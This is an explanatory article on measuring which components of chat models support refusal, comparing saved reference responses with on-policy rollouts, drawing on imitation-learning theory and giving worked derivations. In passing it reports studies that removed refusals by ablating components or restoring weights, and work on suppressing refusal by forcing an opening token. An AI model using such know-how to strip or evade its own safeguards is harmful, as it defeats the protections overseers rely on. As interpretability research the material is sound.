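# Measuring which model components support refusal: reference responses and the model's own text

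## What attribution of refusal measures, and whose text it uses

Developers train chat models to refuse, or decline, certain requests. To find which parts of the network are responsible for refusal, researchers score each part by how much it contributes, which is called attribution. A part, or component, can be anything a researcher can score or switch off: a weight, a neuron, a larger unit, or a direction in the space of the network's internal values. Researchers compute the scores by running the network on text, and studies differ considerably in whose text they use.

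Suppose a user asks a chat model to type out a chapter of a copyrighted novel, and the model answers, "I can't reproduce that chapter, but I can summarise it." To find out which components made it decline, a researcher can feed the request and the saved answer back through the network and calculate how much each component adds to the probability of the answer's words. Or the researcher can switch a component off, let the model answer the request again, ideally many times, and count how often it still declines.

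These two methods can disagree. Suppose that with some component switched off, the model answers, "That book is still in copyright, so a summary will have to do." The model has still refused, so the component affected only the wording. But the saved words have become much less likely, so a test based on them would make the component look important for refusal. A test that uses a saved answer starting with "I can't" could also miss a component that matters only in replies that start with "Sure" and then refuse. Nobody seems to have published a large comparison of the two methods on refusal, so how often they disagree in practice is an open question.

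People use lists of refusal components to modify and monitor models, so it matters what attribution measures. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that uses such a list to prune a model, store its weights at lower precision, edit it or fine-tune it. Someone who prunes a chat model but spares its "refusal components" needs the list to contain the components that keep the model declining, not those that make it open with "I can't". Repairing a model also depends on having the right list. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identifies a small set of components that appear to suppress refusal in reasoning models, with the aim of making those models safer. A monitor that tracks the activity of the listed components would also measure the wrong thing if the list were wrong.

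### How a model writes, and how researchers score its parts

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. To write a reply, it picks one token, appends it to the input and runs again. The text so far is called the prefix. Sampling means picking each token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one. A complete response sampled this way is called a rollout.

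Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, point out something that a chat window hides: the network computes a prediction at every position of its input, and not only at the end. This makes saved text cheap to score. One run over the request and the saved answer gives the probability of every saved word, each conditional on the saved words before it. The procedure is teacher forcing, because the next saved word goes in whatever the model would have written itself. A rollout needs a separate run for each token, and then somebody or something has to judge whether the result is a refusal. (Training on correct prefixes and then generating from one's own creates a related mismatch, exposure bias.)

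Each token position has a running state, called the residual stream, that passes from layer to layer. Attention heads copy information into it from earlier positions. Neurons are single units in the blocks between the attention layers, and they work on one position at a time. No position can read from a later one, so the activity of a head or neuron at the tenth word of a reply depends on the request and the nine words before it, whoever wrote them.

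Researchers have three common ways of scoring a component:

- Ablation switches the component off, or replaces its value with a neutral one, and records what changes.
- Activation patching replaces its value with the value from another run. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model completes a sentence about the location of the Colosseum with "Rome"; after a patch from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, it completes it with "Paris".
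- A gradient score estimates the effect of such a change from the slope of the output with respect to the component, which covers all components in about one forward and one backward pass.

Researchers also choose the neutral value in an ablation, which can be zero, an average or a value from another input. Seth and colleagues note that switching between these can reverse the ranking of attribution methods. Two studies that disagree about refusal components may therefore differ in their neutral values as well as their text.

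### On-policy and off-policy measurement

The terms on-policy and off-policy come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action. A language model's policy is its distribution over next tokens. A measurement is on-policy if it uses text sampled from the model under study, in the same state the researcher is studying, and off-policy if the text comes from a person, another model, or the same model in a different state. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) bases the distinction on whether a model is reading its own output or another model's.

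Work on training already treats the same model in a different state as another source. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) studies how a safer "teacher" model can train a "student", and uses "on-policy" only for corrections on prefixes that the student itself reaches as it changes. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls ordinary fine-tuning "off-policy" even when the model wrote the training responses itself. Those responses stay fixed while training moves the model away from the state that produced them.

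Ablation immediately makes a model's saved responses off-policy. A refusal the intact model generated is on-policy for that model, but once a researcher switches off a neuron, the refusal is text from a different model. Testing the altered model on-policy requires generating new text with it. Researchers can therefore correctly report that they scored components on the model's own responses even if they ran every ablation off-policy.

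### Four choices in one measurement

A study has to choose whose text to use, which tokens to score, whether to let the model write again after removing a component, and whether to measure the likelihood of a text or the rate of refusal. A phrase like "using the model's own output" makes these choices easy to confuse.

A researcher can score the last position of the prompt, the first few tokens of the response, or the whole response. At the end of the prompt, the score does not depend on a prefix from a saved response, and the researcher supplies only the word whose probability stands for refusal. Further into the response, the saved prefix increasingly determines the prediction. In a reply that runs "I'm sorry, but I cannot", the first six tokens leave little doubt about the seventh. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) traced such words through the layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 17 saved refusals.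 By the 23rd of the model's 28 blocks, "sorry" was the top prediction at its position in all 17. The paper adds that this shows when a word becomes the top prediction on a saved text and does not locate a point where the model decides to refuse.

The opening of a reply often indicates whether the reply is a refusal. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, asked Llama-3.1-8B open-ended questions on hazardous subjects. The token "I" opened 99.5% of its 3,713 refusals and 1.7% of its nearly 33,000 other replies. *SDialog* (2025) reports an average probability of 0.95 for "I" as the first token when Llama-3 8B Instruct receives a harmful request.

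The shortcut did less well in other tests. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) compared the probability that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct would open with "I can't" against labels for complete replies to 11,000 prompts. About 88% of refusals began with the phrase, but its probability predicted which prompts the model would refuse with an AUROC of only 0.764, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All these figures also describe unaltered models. If removing a component makes a model begin its refusals with "Unfortunately" instead of "I can't", the probability of "I can't" will fall even though the model still refuses.

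How much the choice of tokens matters may depend on the behaviour. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026), which is not about refusal, computed attributions in Qwen3-4B from the first generated token, the first five tokens, the last token and the whole continuation. Steering with the features from each version moved the output in the same direction.

Letting a model write after a component is removed can change the conclusion about whether the component is necessary. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) set three attention heads of Gemma-4-26B to zero, and the accuracy of its direct answers on visual puzzles fell to chance. When the altered model wrote out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy returned to 100%. The heads seem indispensable if only the direct answers are considered. Testing whether refusal can also work around missing components requires letting the altered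 model write.

Some refusal experiments measure a signal inside the network rather than the model's reply. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) zeroes components and measures how far the internal state moves along a direction associated with refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* ablates attention heads and reports the refusal score of a probe, a small classifier applied to the network's activations. These measurements can show that the internal signal changed, but only generating a new reply can show whether the model now answers differently.

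The target of attribution can be the likelihood of a refusal text or the rate of refusal, which are different quantities. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) flags toxic prompts by how likely a model is to refuse them. Estimating that probability properly was slow, so the paper also tested the probability that the reply starts with a word such as "Sorry", which takes only one run. It notes that this probability can be quite low and still differ widely between toxic and harmless prompts. That difference is enough for a detector, but in attribution, a component could double a very small probability and leave practically every reply unchanged. First-token probabilities can also point to a different answer from the one the model writes. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the option with the highest first-token probability in Llama2-7b-Chat differed from the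 option in its written answer 51.4% of the time.

Measuring a refusal rate requires repeated sampling, because a model may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on another. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models at four temperatures, with five random seeds each, and had another model label every reply as refusal, partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got more than one label over the 20 attempts. One request for a copyrighted passage got ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full answers. Some of this variation is noise from the labelling and the hardware, since 5–12% of prompts changed label even at temperature zero. Whatever the cause, a difference between one reply before an ablation and one reply after it is weak evidence that the component had any effect.

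The same attribution method can serve either target. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) introduce a method that learns component scores by gradient descent. On standard benchmarks, they train it to preserve the gap between the logits of two fixed next tokens. For refusal, they alter the model's weights at each step, sample new completions from the altered model, and have a judge model rate them. This is strictly on-policy, because every altered model generates its own text. They used the resulting scores to select 1% of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Restoring those weights to their pre-chat-training values removed refusals and left the model's capabilities largely intact. However, the judge rates how helpful a reply is to a harmful request, and would presumably rate a garbled reply as low as a refusal, so the target is not quite the refusal rate.

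### The Llama-2 patching experiments of 2023

An early study, *Refusal mechanisms* (andyrdt, 2023), posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2023, looked for the attention heads behind refusal in Llama-2-7b-chat. It used 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions, all of the form "Tell me how to make a …". It measured refusal as the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure" at the last token of the prompt. This measure used no response text, and it cleanly separated the harmful instructions from the harmless ones.

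The experiment then patched activations from harmful runs into harmless ones and measured how this number changed. Six heads had an unusually large effect. With those six patched, the model answered a request for a pie recipe with "I'm happy to help you with your pie-making adventure!" It then said it could not provide a recipe containing illegal ingredients, and suggested apple, pumpkin and cherry. A rule that treats "I" as the sign of refusal would count this reply as a refusal, but a person reading it would hesitate to call it one. When the heads' contribution was doubled, the model explicitly refused to explain pies, then gave general tips on making them.

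In the comments on the post, a reader asked about the reverse experiment, which the author had already tried. On harmful requests, the model still refused when the six heads were ablated or when their values were patched in from harmless requests. In *Refusal mechanisms*, the author interprets the heads as sufficient to induce refusal but not necessary for it, because other pathways can also trigger it. Given this redundancy, a correct list of components that can cause refusal may still be a poor guide to what happens when they are removed. The post reports only a handful of replies from one model and no refusal rates, and it does not show that next-token scoring picked the wrong heads. But the redundancy became apparent only when the model wrote new replies.

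The follow-up by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, covered 13 chat models and scored refusal by searching their generated replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". This is closer to measuring what a user sees, but phrase matching misses refusals in unusual words and counts a reply as a refusal even if it apologises and then complies.

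## What imitation learning says about learning from someone else's text

A saved refusal tests a model only on the prefixes in that refusal, which may differ from the prefixes the model would write itself. Researchers in imitation learning have studied the same gap in training. They train a program, the learner, to copy an expert, such as a human driver, from recordings of what the expert did in each situation, or state. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the learner to predict the expert's action in every recorded state. The recordings contain only states the expert got into, but once the learner takes over, its own actions determine which states come next. Its mistakes can send a car heading off the track, and recordings of good driving contain few examples of that.

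### The cost of an early mistake

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show how much error this can cause. They consider a task of T steps in which each wrong action adds 1 to the loss, and a learner that errs with probability ε on the states the expert visited.

If the learner always stayed among those states, it would make Tε mistakes on average. But a mistake can lead to a state that isn't in the recordings, where the learner has had no training and, in the worst case, gets every remaining step wrong. Each of the T steps has a chance of about ε of such a mistake, and one mistake can make up to T steps wrong, so the expected number of extra mistakes is at most T²ε.

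For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the learner would make one mistake if errors did not compound, and the bound allows 100. The result depends on what happens after a mistake:

| Behaviour after a mistake | Expected mistakes in 100 steps |
|---|---|
| The learner returns at once to states the expert visited | 1 |
| Every later output is wrong until a second mistake cancels the first | about 29 |
| The learner never recovers, and its first mistake has a 1% chance at each step | about 37 |
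| The learner always errs at step one and never recovers | 100 |

The figure of 29 comes from a formula that Ross and colleagues quote from earlier work on sequence prediction. The learner in the last row errs only at the first of 100 expert states, so its average error is 1%. A test on the expert's recordings would give 1% in all four rows. Such a test cannot measure whether the learner recovers from its errors, because it puts the learner back in the expert's next state after every prediction.

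### DAgger

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects training data in the states the learner reaches:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task. In early rounds the expert may take some of the actions, so that the learner does not get hopelessly stuck.
3. The expert labels each state in the new run with the action it would have taken there.
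4. The new data joins all the earlier data, a new learner trains on the whole set, and the process returns to step 2.

After the last round, the researcher keeps the learner that did best in validation. Its extra cost over the expert is at most uTε′ plus a constant. Here ε′ is the error of the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, on the states from all the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T. For example, with u = 1, ε′ = 0.01 and T = 100, the main term is 1. When a mistake can't be repaired, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with T².

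The guarantee requires an expert who can label any state the learner reaches, so a fixed set of recordings is not enough. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT, and faster if each round contains only a few runs. The training method must also be "no-regret", meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Ross and colleagues ensure this by using a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not have, so the theorem is at best a guide for language models.

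In the DAgger experiments, the method's benefit depended on how much the learner's actions changed its later inputs. In a kart-racing game, the cloned driver kept falling off the track even with extra laps of expert driving, because the laps were similar and didn't show how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the recordings never showed how to get unstuck.

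The third task, reading handwritten words letter by letter, is closer to text generation. Accuracy was 82% when the program read each letter separately and 83.6% when it trained with the correct previous letter as an extra input. DAgger raised it to 85.5%. Ross and colleagues point out that only a small part of the input in this task depends on earlier predictions.

### Scheduled sampling and Huszár's objection

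Text generation fits the same framework. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) treat the prefix as the state and the next token as the action. Adding the token to the prefix gives the next state. Training on real text by teacher forcing is then behaviour cloning with a particular loss.

Scheduled sampling was an earlier attempt to close the gap. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. For each token in a training text, the model receives the true previous token with probability p, and otherwise a token it has just predicted itself. Either way, the target is the next token of the original text. The probability p starts close to 1, because an untrained model would produce nonsense, and falls during training.

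On image captioning, scheduled sampling raised BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. Using random words instead of the model's own raised it to 29.2, so some of the gain probably came from adding noise of any kind. A model that always trained on its own tokens scored only 11.2. On a grammar-parsing task, scheduled sampling raised the score from 86.54 to 88.08, while a model that always trained on its own tokens often produced invalid parse trees.

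Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, found a flaw in the objective. Suppose a training set contains two phrases equally often, "New York" and "Los Angeles". In a "Los Angeles" example, the coin flip replaces "Los" with the model's own first word, "New". The target is still "Angeles", so training rewards the model for writing "New Angeles". If the first word is always replaced, the loss is lowest when the model gives "York" and "Angeles" a probability of one half each, whatever the first word was. With a fair coin, the loss is lowest when the model gives "York" a probability of three quarters after "New", although the correct probability is 1.

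Huszár proved for two-symbol sequences that the objective of scheduled sampling is improper, meaning that a model matching the true distribution does not minimize it. As p, the probability of feeding the model the true previous symbol instead of its own, falls to zero, the minimum moves to a model that ignores the prefix and predicts symbols only by how common they are at each position. Huszár suggested that the method worked in practice because training stopped before reaching that minimum.

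DAgger avoids the flaw because the expert provides a new label for the state the learner actually reached. A collection of texts cannot do this, because it records what came after "Los" but not what should follow a word the model wrote instead.

### How serious is exposure bias in language models?

Scheduled sampling and its successors are based on the assumption that exposure bias does real damage. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles and gave it the first 20 words of an article, followed by a longer passage that was either the real continuation or one the model had written. The model then wrote 20 more words. If exposure bias were serious, the model should write noticeably better after the real continuation.

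For prefixes of 20 to 60 words, the model continued its own text about as well as real text. Its scores for quality and diversity after real prefixes were between 0.998 and 1.008 times its scores after its own. Shuffling the words of the real prefix lowered BLEU by 6% to 10%, so the measure could detect bad prefixes. Human raters saw a gap of about 1% in quality and 3% in consistency with the context. None of the gaps clearly grew with the length of the prefix.

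He and colleagues also wanted to compare the model's next-word probabilities with the true ones, which nobody knows for real text. They therefore trained a small model on text written by a large one and treated the large model's probabilities as the true ones. By one standard measure of distance, the small model's probabilities were 1% to 3% further from the large model's after prefixes the small model had written than after prefixes the large model had written. After shuffled prefixes, they were almost 90% further away.

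He and colleagues also found that when the model continued from a shuffled prefix, the damage to its text shrank as it wrote more, which they call self-recovery. In the worst case for behaviour cloning, errors compound instead. They acknowledge that a model that ignored the prefix when choosing words would easily pass their test, so a small gap does not mean that the text is good.

Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, argued that exposure bias is a failure to generalise. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the true words before it. Training a model to give real sentences high probability therefore means training it on true prefixes, and a model with enough capacity can match its training data this way. Problems arise on unfamiliar prefixes, as they do for any model on unfamiliar input. On this view, methods like scheduled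 sampling are forms of regularisation, and researchers judge them by a standard other than likelihood, usually without saying what it is.

Arora and colleagues found, less reassuringly, that GPT-2's accumulated error grew almost quadratically with the length of the text. They had the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 continue 20,000 Wikipedia prompts up to a length of 512 tokens. The expert was a copy of the model trained further on Wikipedia. They measured how far the two models' next-token probabilities diverged on GPT-2's own text, and compared this with the divergence on real text. The error was 61% above the level expected without accumulation when GPT-2 always picked the most likely token, and 39% above it with ordinary sampling.

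The curve has the shape the theory predicts, but the effect is far below the worst case. An excess of 61% means 1.6 times the error without accumulation, while the T²ε bound for a text of 512 tokens is 512 times that error. Length may also explain part of the disagreement with He and colleagues. Arora and colleagues found that the percentage excess grows roughly in proportion to length, so an excess of 39% at about 500 tokens implies about 5% at 60 tokens. That is not far from the 1% to 3% that He and colleagues measured, although they used a different measure and saw no upward trend. Another doubt is that the expert, itself a language model, may have been unreliable on GPT-2's stranger passages.

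The most relevant result for attribution is about perplexity, the standard score for language models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text under teacher forcing. Across text lengths, log perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error on real prefixes, which is expected almost by definition. Its correlation with the error per token on the model's own text was only 0.40. Like perplexity, attribution on a reference response uses the likelihood of fixed text given fixed prefixes.

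### Where the question stands in 2025 and 2026

Few researchers now defend the simplest account of error accumulation, which assumes that every token has the same independent chance e of being wrong, so a text of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 0.01 and n = 100, that would be 37%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a transformer's errors are not independent, because it can look back over its own output, and cites evidence that error rates sometimes fall as a text goes on.

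Recent work on distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model, still uses the quadratic worst case and the excess-error measure from Arora and colleagues. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives the worst case again for distillation, and *DistillLens* (2026) applies the excess-error measure to distilled language models. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) reports that exposure bias persists in distilled models that process both images and text.

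Much of the practical work has moved to on-policy distillation. The student writes a response, and the teacher provides next-token probabilities for each prefix of that response. Training then moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) traces the method back to DAgger and scheduled sampling. The teacher serves as DAgger's expert, which a collection of texts could not do.

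Huszár argued in 2015 that a text generator should ideally minimise the reverse KL divergence, which penalises the model for writing things that are unlikely under the true distribution. He considered this impractical because a collection of texts contains samples but no probabilities. A teacher model also removes this obstacle, because it assigns a probability to every token. On-policy distillation commonly uses the reverse KL divergence.

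Developers disagree on whether on-policy distillation is worth the compute it takes. According to Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, the developers of GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 used it, while those of MAI-Thinking-1 and Step 3.5 Flash trained on fixed text from the teachers. Xie and colleagues compared the approaches on four models of up to 8 billion parameters, tuning each method separately, and found nearly the same accuracy on the trained tasks. For the largest model, on-policy training took 14.8 to 23.1 times as many GPU-hours as ordinary fine-tuning on the teachers' text, not counting the one-time compute for generating that text.

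They also repeated four published comparisons that had favoured on-policy training. When they improved the tuning and trained only on the teachers' successful responses, the on-policy advantage shrank in all four, in one case from 34 points to 3. This is good evidence that some reported benefits of on-policy text came from weak baselines.

The source of the text mattered more when the teacher was much larger than the student. On one set of tasks, a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on fixed text recovered 99% of its 8-billion-parameter teachers' gains, compared with 73% when trained on its own text (on-policy). But training on fixed text lowered its scores on unrelated benchmarks by an average of 14.8 points, compared with 3.3 points for on-policy training. In the main comparison, the teachers and student had started from the same model, so their texts probably differed less.

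On-policy distillation has its own mismatch, because the teacher has to read text it would not have written. *ADWIN* (2026) found that later in the student's responses, the text drifted away from the tokens the teacher preferred and the teacher's predictions became less certain. The paper calls this a reversed exposure bias. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) notes that a teacher able to solve a problem from scratch may still give poor guidance partway through a student's flawed attempt. In *Meet Students Where They Are*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first train the teacher to reach correct answers from the student's unfinished responses. This improved the students' average results on mathematical benchmarks over standard on-policy distillation.

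### On-policy distillation of refusal in SafeSteer

Li, An and colleagues (2026) apply on-policy distillation to refusal in *SafeSteer*. Their teacher is the student's starting model with a refusal direction added to its internal state, following Arditi and colleagues, which makes it refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. The method selects the 50 "safety tokens" whose probability the direction raises most consistently. The student then writes its own responses to 100 harmful prompts, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's on those 50 tokens only.

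Li and colleagues' results differ between model families. The attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, averaged over seven benchmarks, fell from 4.59% to 1.48% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 2.87% to 0.91% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. It fell only slightly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 3.75% to 3.54%. Average scores on general abilities changed by less than one point in all four models tested.

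These figures do not show that the student's own text made the difference, because none of the training-stage ablations trains with the same loss on fixed responses. They change the loss or the set of tokens instead.

The choice of text did matter when Li and colleagues selected the safety tokens. They normally used the steered teacher's responses to harmless requests, which are refusals. When they used the unsteered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses instead, the selection consisted mostly of paragraph breaks, and training on those tokens raised the attack success rate on one benchmark from 1% to 75%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model's safety training affecting mainly its first few tokens. There may also be a simpler reason, which is that an ordinary model has no reason to refuse harmless requests, so its responses would contain few refusals to learn from.

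The selection also depended on the length of the text. With only the first token of each response, the method picked openings such as "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". With seven tokens, it picked words from the reasons for refusing, such as "illegal", "unethical" and "harmful". Attribution may also pick out different components depending on whether the scored text includes the explanation.

### What carries over to attribution

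Attribution does not train a learner whose errors could compound, so the T²ε bound does not limit how wrong a component's score can be. As in imitation learning, though, the result depends on which states are visited. A score from recorded text measures a component's effect after the prefixes in that text. It can miss a component that matters after other openings, and it will be too high for one that matters mainly after prefixes the model rarely writes.

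Ablation makes the problem worse, as letting the learner act for itself does in imitation learning. If the altered model starts its reply with "Sure" instead of "I can't", it may go on to comply, or it may recover and refuse in the next sentence. A test on the saved refusal covers neither case, because it makes the model continue from "I can't" regardless of what the model would have written. The test can therefore understate the importance of a component whose removal leads to compliance. The redundancy in the Llama-2 patching experiments resembles the case where the model recovers.

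The small effects that He and colleagues measured are only limited reassurance. They compared real text with text from an intact model, and the damage was much larger when they shuffled the prefix. None of these studies measured how far an ablated model's prefixes depart from its saved responses. Refusals are often short, which leaves little room for errors to build up, but a single early token can determine whether the model refuses or answers.

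The reversed exposure bias also has a parallel in imitation learning. A model given a reference response by another author is in the position of a teacher given a student's text, and its predictions may be a poor guide to how it behaves on its own text.

Huszár's objection would apply to any attribution method that copied scheduled sampling by mixing the model's own tokens into a saved refusal. Once the model has written "Sure", the next word of the saved refusal is no longer the right target. An attribution method modeled on DAgger would need an expert, such as a judge that reads the new reply and decides whether it is a refusal.

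## The mathematics of the two measurements

Let R(y) be a judge's verdict on a reply y, equal to 1 if the reply is a refusal and 0 otherwise. To compare the likelihood of a saved refusal with the rate of refusal, we multiply a component's output by a number g, called a gate. The model is intact at g = 1, and the component is off at g = 0. Each value of g gives a slightly different model, with its own probability p(y | x) of answering prompt x with reply y.

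### From the likelihood of one text to the rate of refusal

A component's reference score is the derivative of the log probability of a reference response r with respect to the gate:

reference score = d log p(r | x)/dg = Σₜ d log p(rₜ | x, r₁ … rₜ₋₁)/dg

The sum runs over the tokens of the response, because the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities and the log of a product is a sum. A positive score means that a slightly stronger component would make the saved text more likely.

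The refusal rate J is the average verdict over the replies the model writes, which is the same as the total probability of all refusals:

J(g) = E[R(y)] = Σ R(y) p(y | x), summed over all possible replies y

Its derivative takes three steps:

1. The verdict on a given text does not depend on the gate, so only the probabilities change: dJ/dg = Σ R(y) dp(y | x)/dg.
2. The derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p, so dp/dg = p × d log p/dg.
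3. Substituting this puts p back into the sum as a weight, which makes the sum an average over the model's own replies:

dJ/dg = E[ R(y) × Σₜ d log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)/dg ]

*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) derives this result for probability distributions in general. Statisticians call it the score-function estimator, and reinforcement learning researchers call it REINFORCE. The probabilities must vary smoothly with the gate, but R need not, so the judge can be a person, another model or a list of phrases. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) uses a language model as its example, with a reward in place of the verdict.

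Replies that are not refusals have R = 0 and drop out of the average. What remains is

dJ/dg = J × (mean signed score over the model's own refusals)

where the signed score of a reply is the same quantity as the reference score, with that reply as the reference. Both measurements therefore involve teacher forcing. They differ in whose text the researcher feeds in, and in whether the researcher averages over many refusals or uses only one.

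A second identity shows what a single reference adds. If r is a refusal, the model's probability of writing it is the refusal rate times the share of refusals that have exactly this wording. Taking logs and then derivatives gives

reference score = d log J/dg + d log p(r | x, refusal)/dg

The term with J is the component's proportional effect on the refusal rate. The other term is the component's effect on which wording the model uses when it refuses. This wording term averages to zero over the model's own refusals, because the shares of all the wordings add up to 1, so when one grows, others must shrink. A measurement with a single reference doesn't average over wordings, so the wording term remains in the result.

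The wording term can be much larger than the effect on refusal. The log of a 98% refusal rate is about −0.02. A particular 50-token refusal has a log probability of about −35 if each token has a probability of one half, so a component has far more room to change the wording.

Even short phrases can have very low probabilities. Habibi and colleagues fitted a simple model to the log probability that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct would open with "I can't". On one set of harmful prompts, a cutoff of about −28, or a probability of less than one in a trillion, best separated refused prompts from answered ones. But the phrase opens 88% of refusals, so it can't be that unlikely in the replies themselves. The two figures presumably come from different contexts, such as different prompt formats. An easy way to check for this kind of mismatch is to compare the average probability of an opening with the share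 of rollouts that start with it, since the two should match.

### A worked example with one token

Suppose a model's whole reply is one of three tokens: "I cannot" with probability 0.60, "Sorry" with probability 0.38, or "Sure" with probability 0.02. The first two are refusals, so the refusal rate is 98%. Component A adds 5 to the logit of "I cannot", and component B subtracts 5 from the logit of "Sure".

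For a single token, the score is the component's effect on that token's logit minus its probability-weighted average effect on all the logits. A's average effect is 0.60 × 5 = 3, so it scores 5 − 3 = 2 on "I cannot" and −3 on each of the other two. B's average effect is 0.02 × (−5) = −0.1, so it scores 0.1 on both refusals and −4.9 on "Sure".

| | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| Score with "I cannot" as the reference | 2.0 | 0.1 |
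| Score with "Sorry" as the reference | −3.0 | 0.1 |
| Mean signed score over the model's refusals | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Mean absolute score over the model's refusals | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Derivative of the refusal rate | 0.06 | 0.098 |
| Refusal rate after removal | 95% | 25% |

With "I cannot" as the reference, A looks 20 times as important as B. But most of the probability that A adds to "I cannot" comes from "Sorry", which is also a refusal. A's effect on the refusal rate is 0.60 × 2 − 0.38 × 3 = 0.06, compared with 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.098 for B. With "Sorry" as the reference, a researcher would conclude that A reduces refusal.

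Removing each component confirms the ranking from the refusal rate. Without A, the odds of "I cannot" fall by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and the model mostly outputs "Sorry" instead. Without B, the odds of "Sure" rise by the same factor, and the model complies three times out of four.

These invented numbers show that a reference can reverse a ranking, but not how often this happens in real models. The reversal depends on the model having another common way to refuse. If "I cannot" made up nearly all refusals, the wording term would be close to zero and the two measurements would agree.

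### Why absolute values bring the problem back

Using the model's own text does not help if the researcher drops the signs of the scores. In the example, A's scores of 2 and −3 nearly cancel over the model's refusals, but the mean of their absolute values is 2.4, so A again scores far higher than B. At least one published score for refusal components takes absolute values.

In other settings, there is a good reason to take absolute values before averaging. *AtP* (2024) studies attribution patching, which uses a gradient to estimate the effects of activation patching. The method takes absolute values before averaging over pairs of prompts because otherwise a component with a large positive effect on some prompts and a large negative effect on others could look unimportant.

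Averaging absolute scores makes sense across prompts, because a component that raises refusal on one request and lowers it on another does matter for refusal. Across several replies to the same prompt, opposite signs may reflect only a choice between wordings. A researcher can let these cancel by averaging the signed scores over the replies to each prompt, then taking absolute values before averaging across prompts. This requires a fair number of replies per prompt, because noise alone will make the absolute value of an average positive.

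### Saturation near 100% refusal

The derivative of the refusal rate has a weakness of its own. The mean signed score over all of a model's replies is zero, again because probabilities add up to 1. Combining this with the earlier formula gives

dJ/dg = J(1 − J) × (mean score over refusals − mean score over other replies)

The factor J(1 − J) is 0.25 when the model refuses half the time, 0.0196 when it refuses 98% of the time, and approaches zero as the rate approaches 100%. Developers train models to refuse some requests almost every time, so nearly every component will have a derivative close to zero on those requests. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) describes the same factor in classifiers, where the gradient of an output probability S contains S(1 − S).

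Removing a component can have a large effect even when its derivative is small. In the example, a straight line drawn from B's derivative predicts that removing B will lower refusal from 98% to 88%, but the true figure is 25%. For A, the line predicts 92% and the true figure is 95%. The predictions correctly rank B's effect above A's, but they get the sizes wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a similar case, in which the slope at the starting point is 0.034 but the full change is 0.993.

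Reference scores saturate too. B scores only 0.1 on "I cannot" because "Sure" has just 2% of the probability, so little can shift away from it. A scores 2.0 because "Sorry" still has 38%. When a model refuses almost every time, the reference score therefore mostly measures wording.

One remedy is to average the slope over the whole path from g = 1 to g = 0, as the integrated gradients method does for inputs. For B, averaging the exact slopes at five evenly spaced settings of the gate predicts a fall of 72 points, close to the true 73. But each setting gives a different model, so an on-policy estimate needs new rollouts at every setting for every component.

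Another remedy is to use the log-odds of refusal, log(J/(1 − J)), whose derivative has no J(1 − J) factor. The derivative is 5.0 for B and 3.1 for A, while removing B lowers the log-odds by 5.0 and removing A lowers them by 0.9. Estimating the derivative requires scores on replies that are not refusals, and at a refusal rate of 98%, only about two in 100 rollouts produce one.

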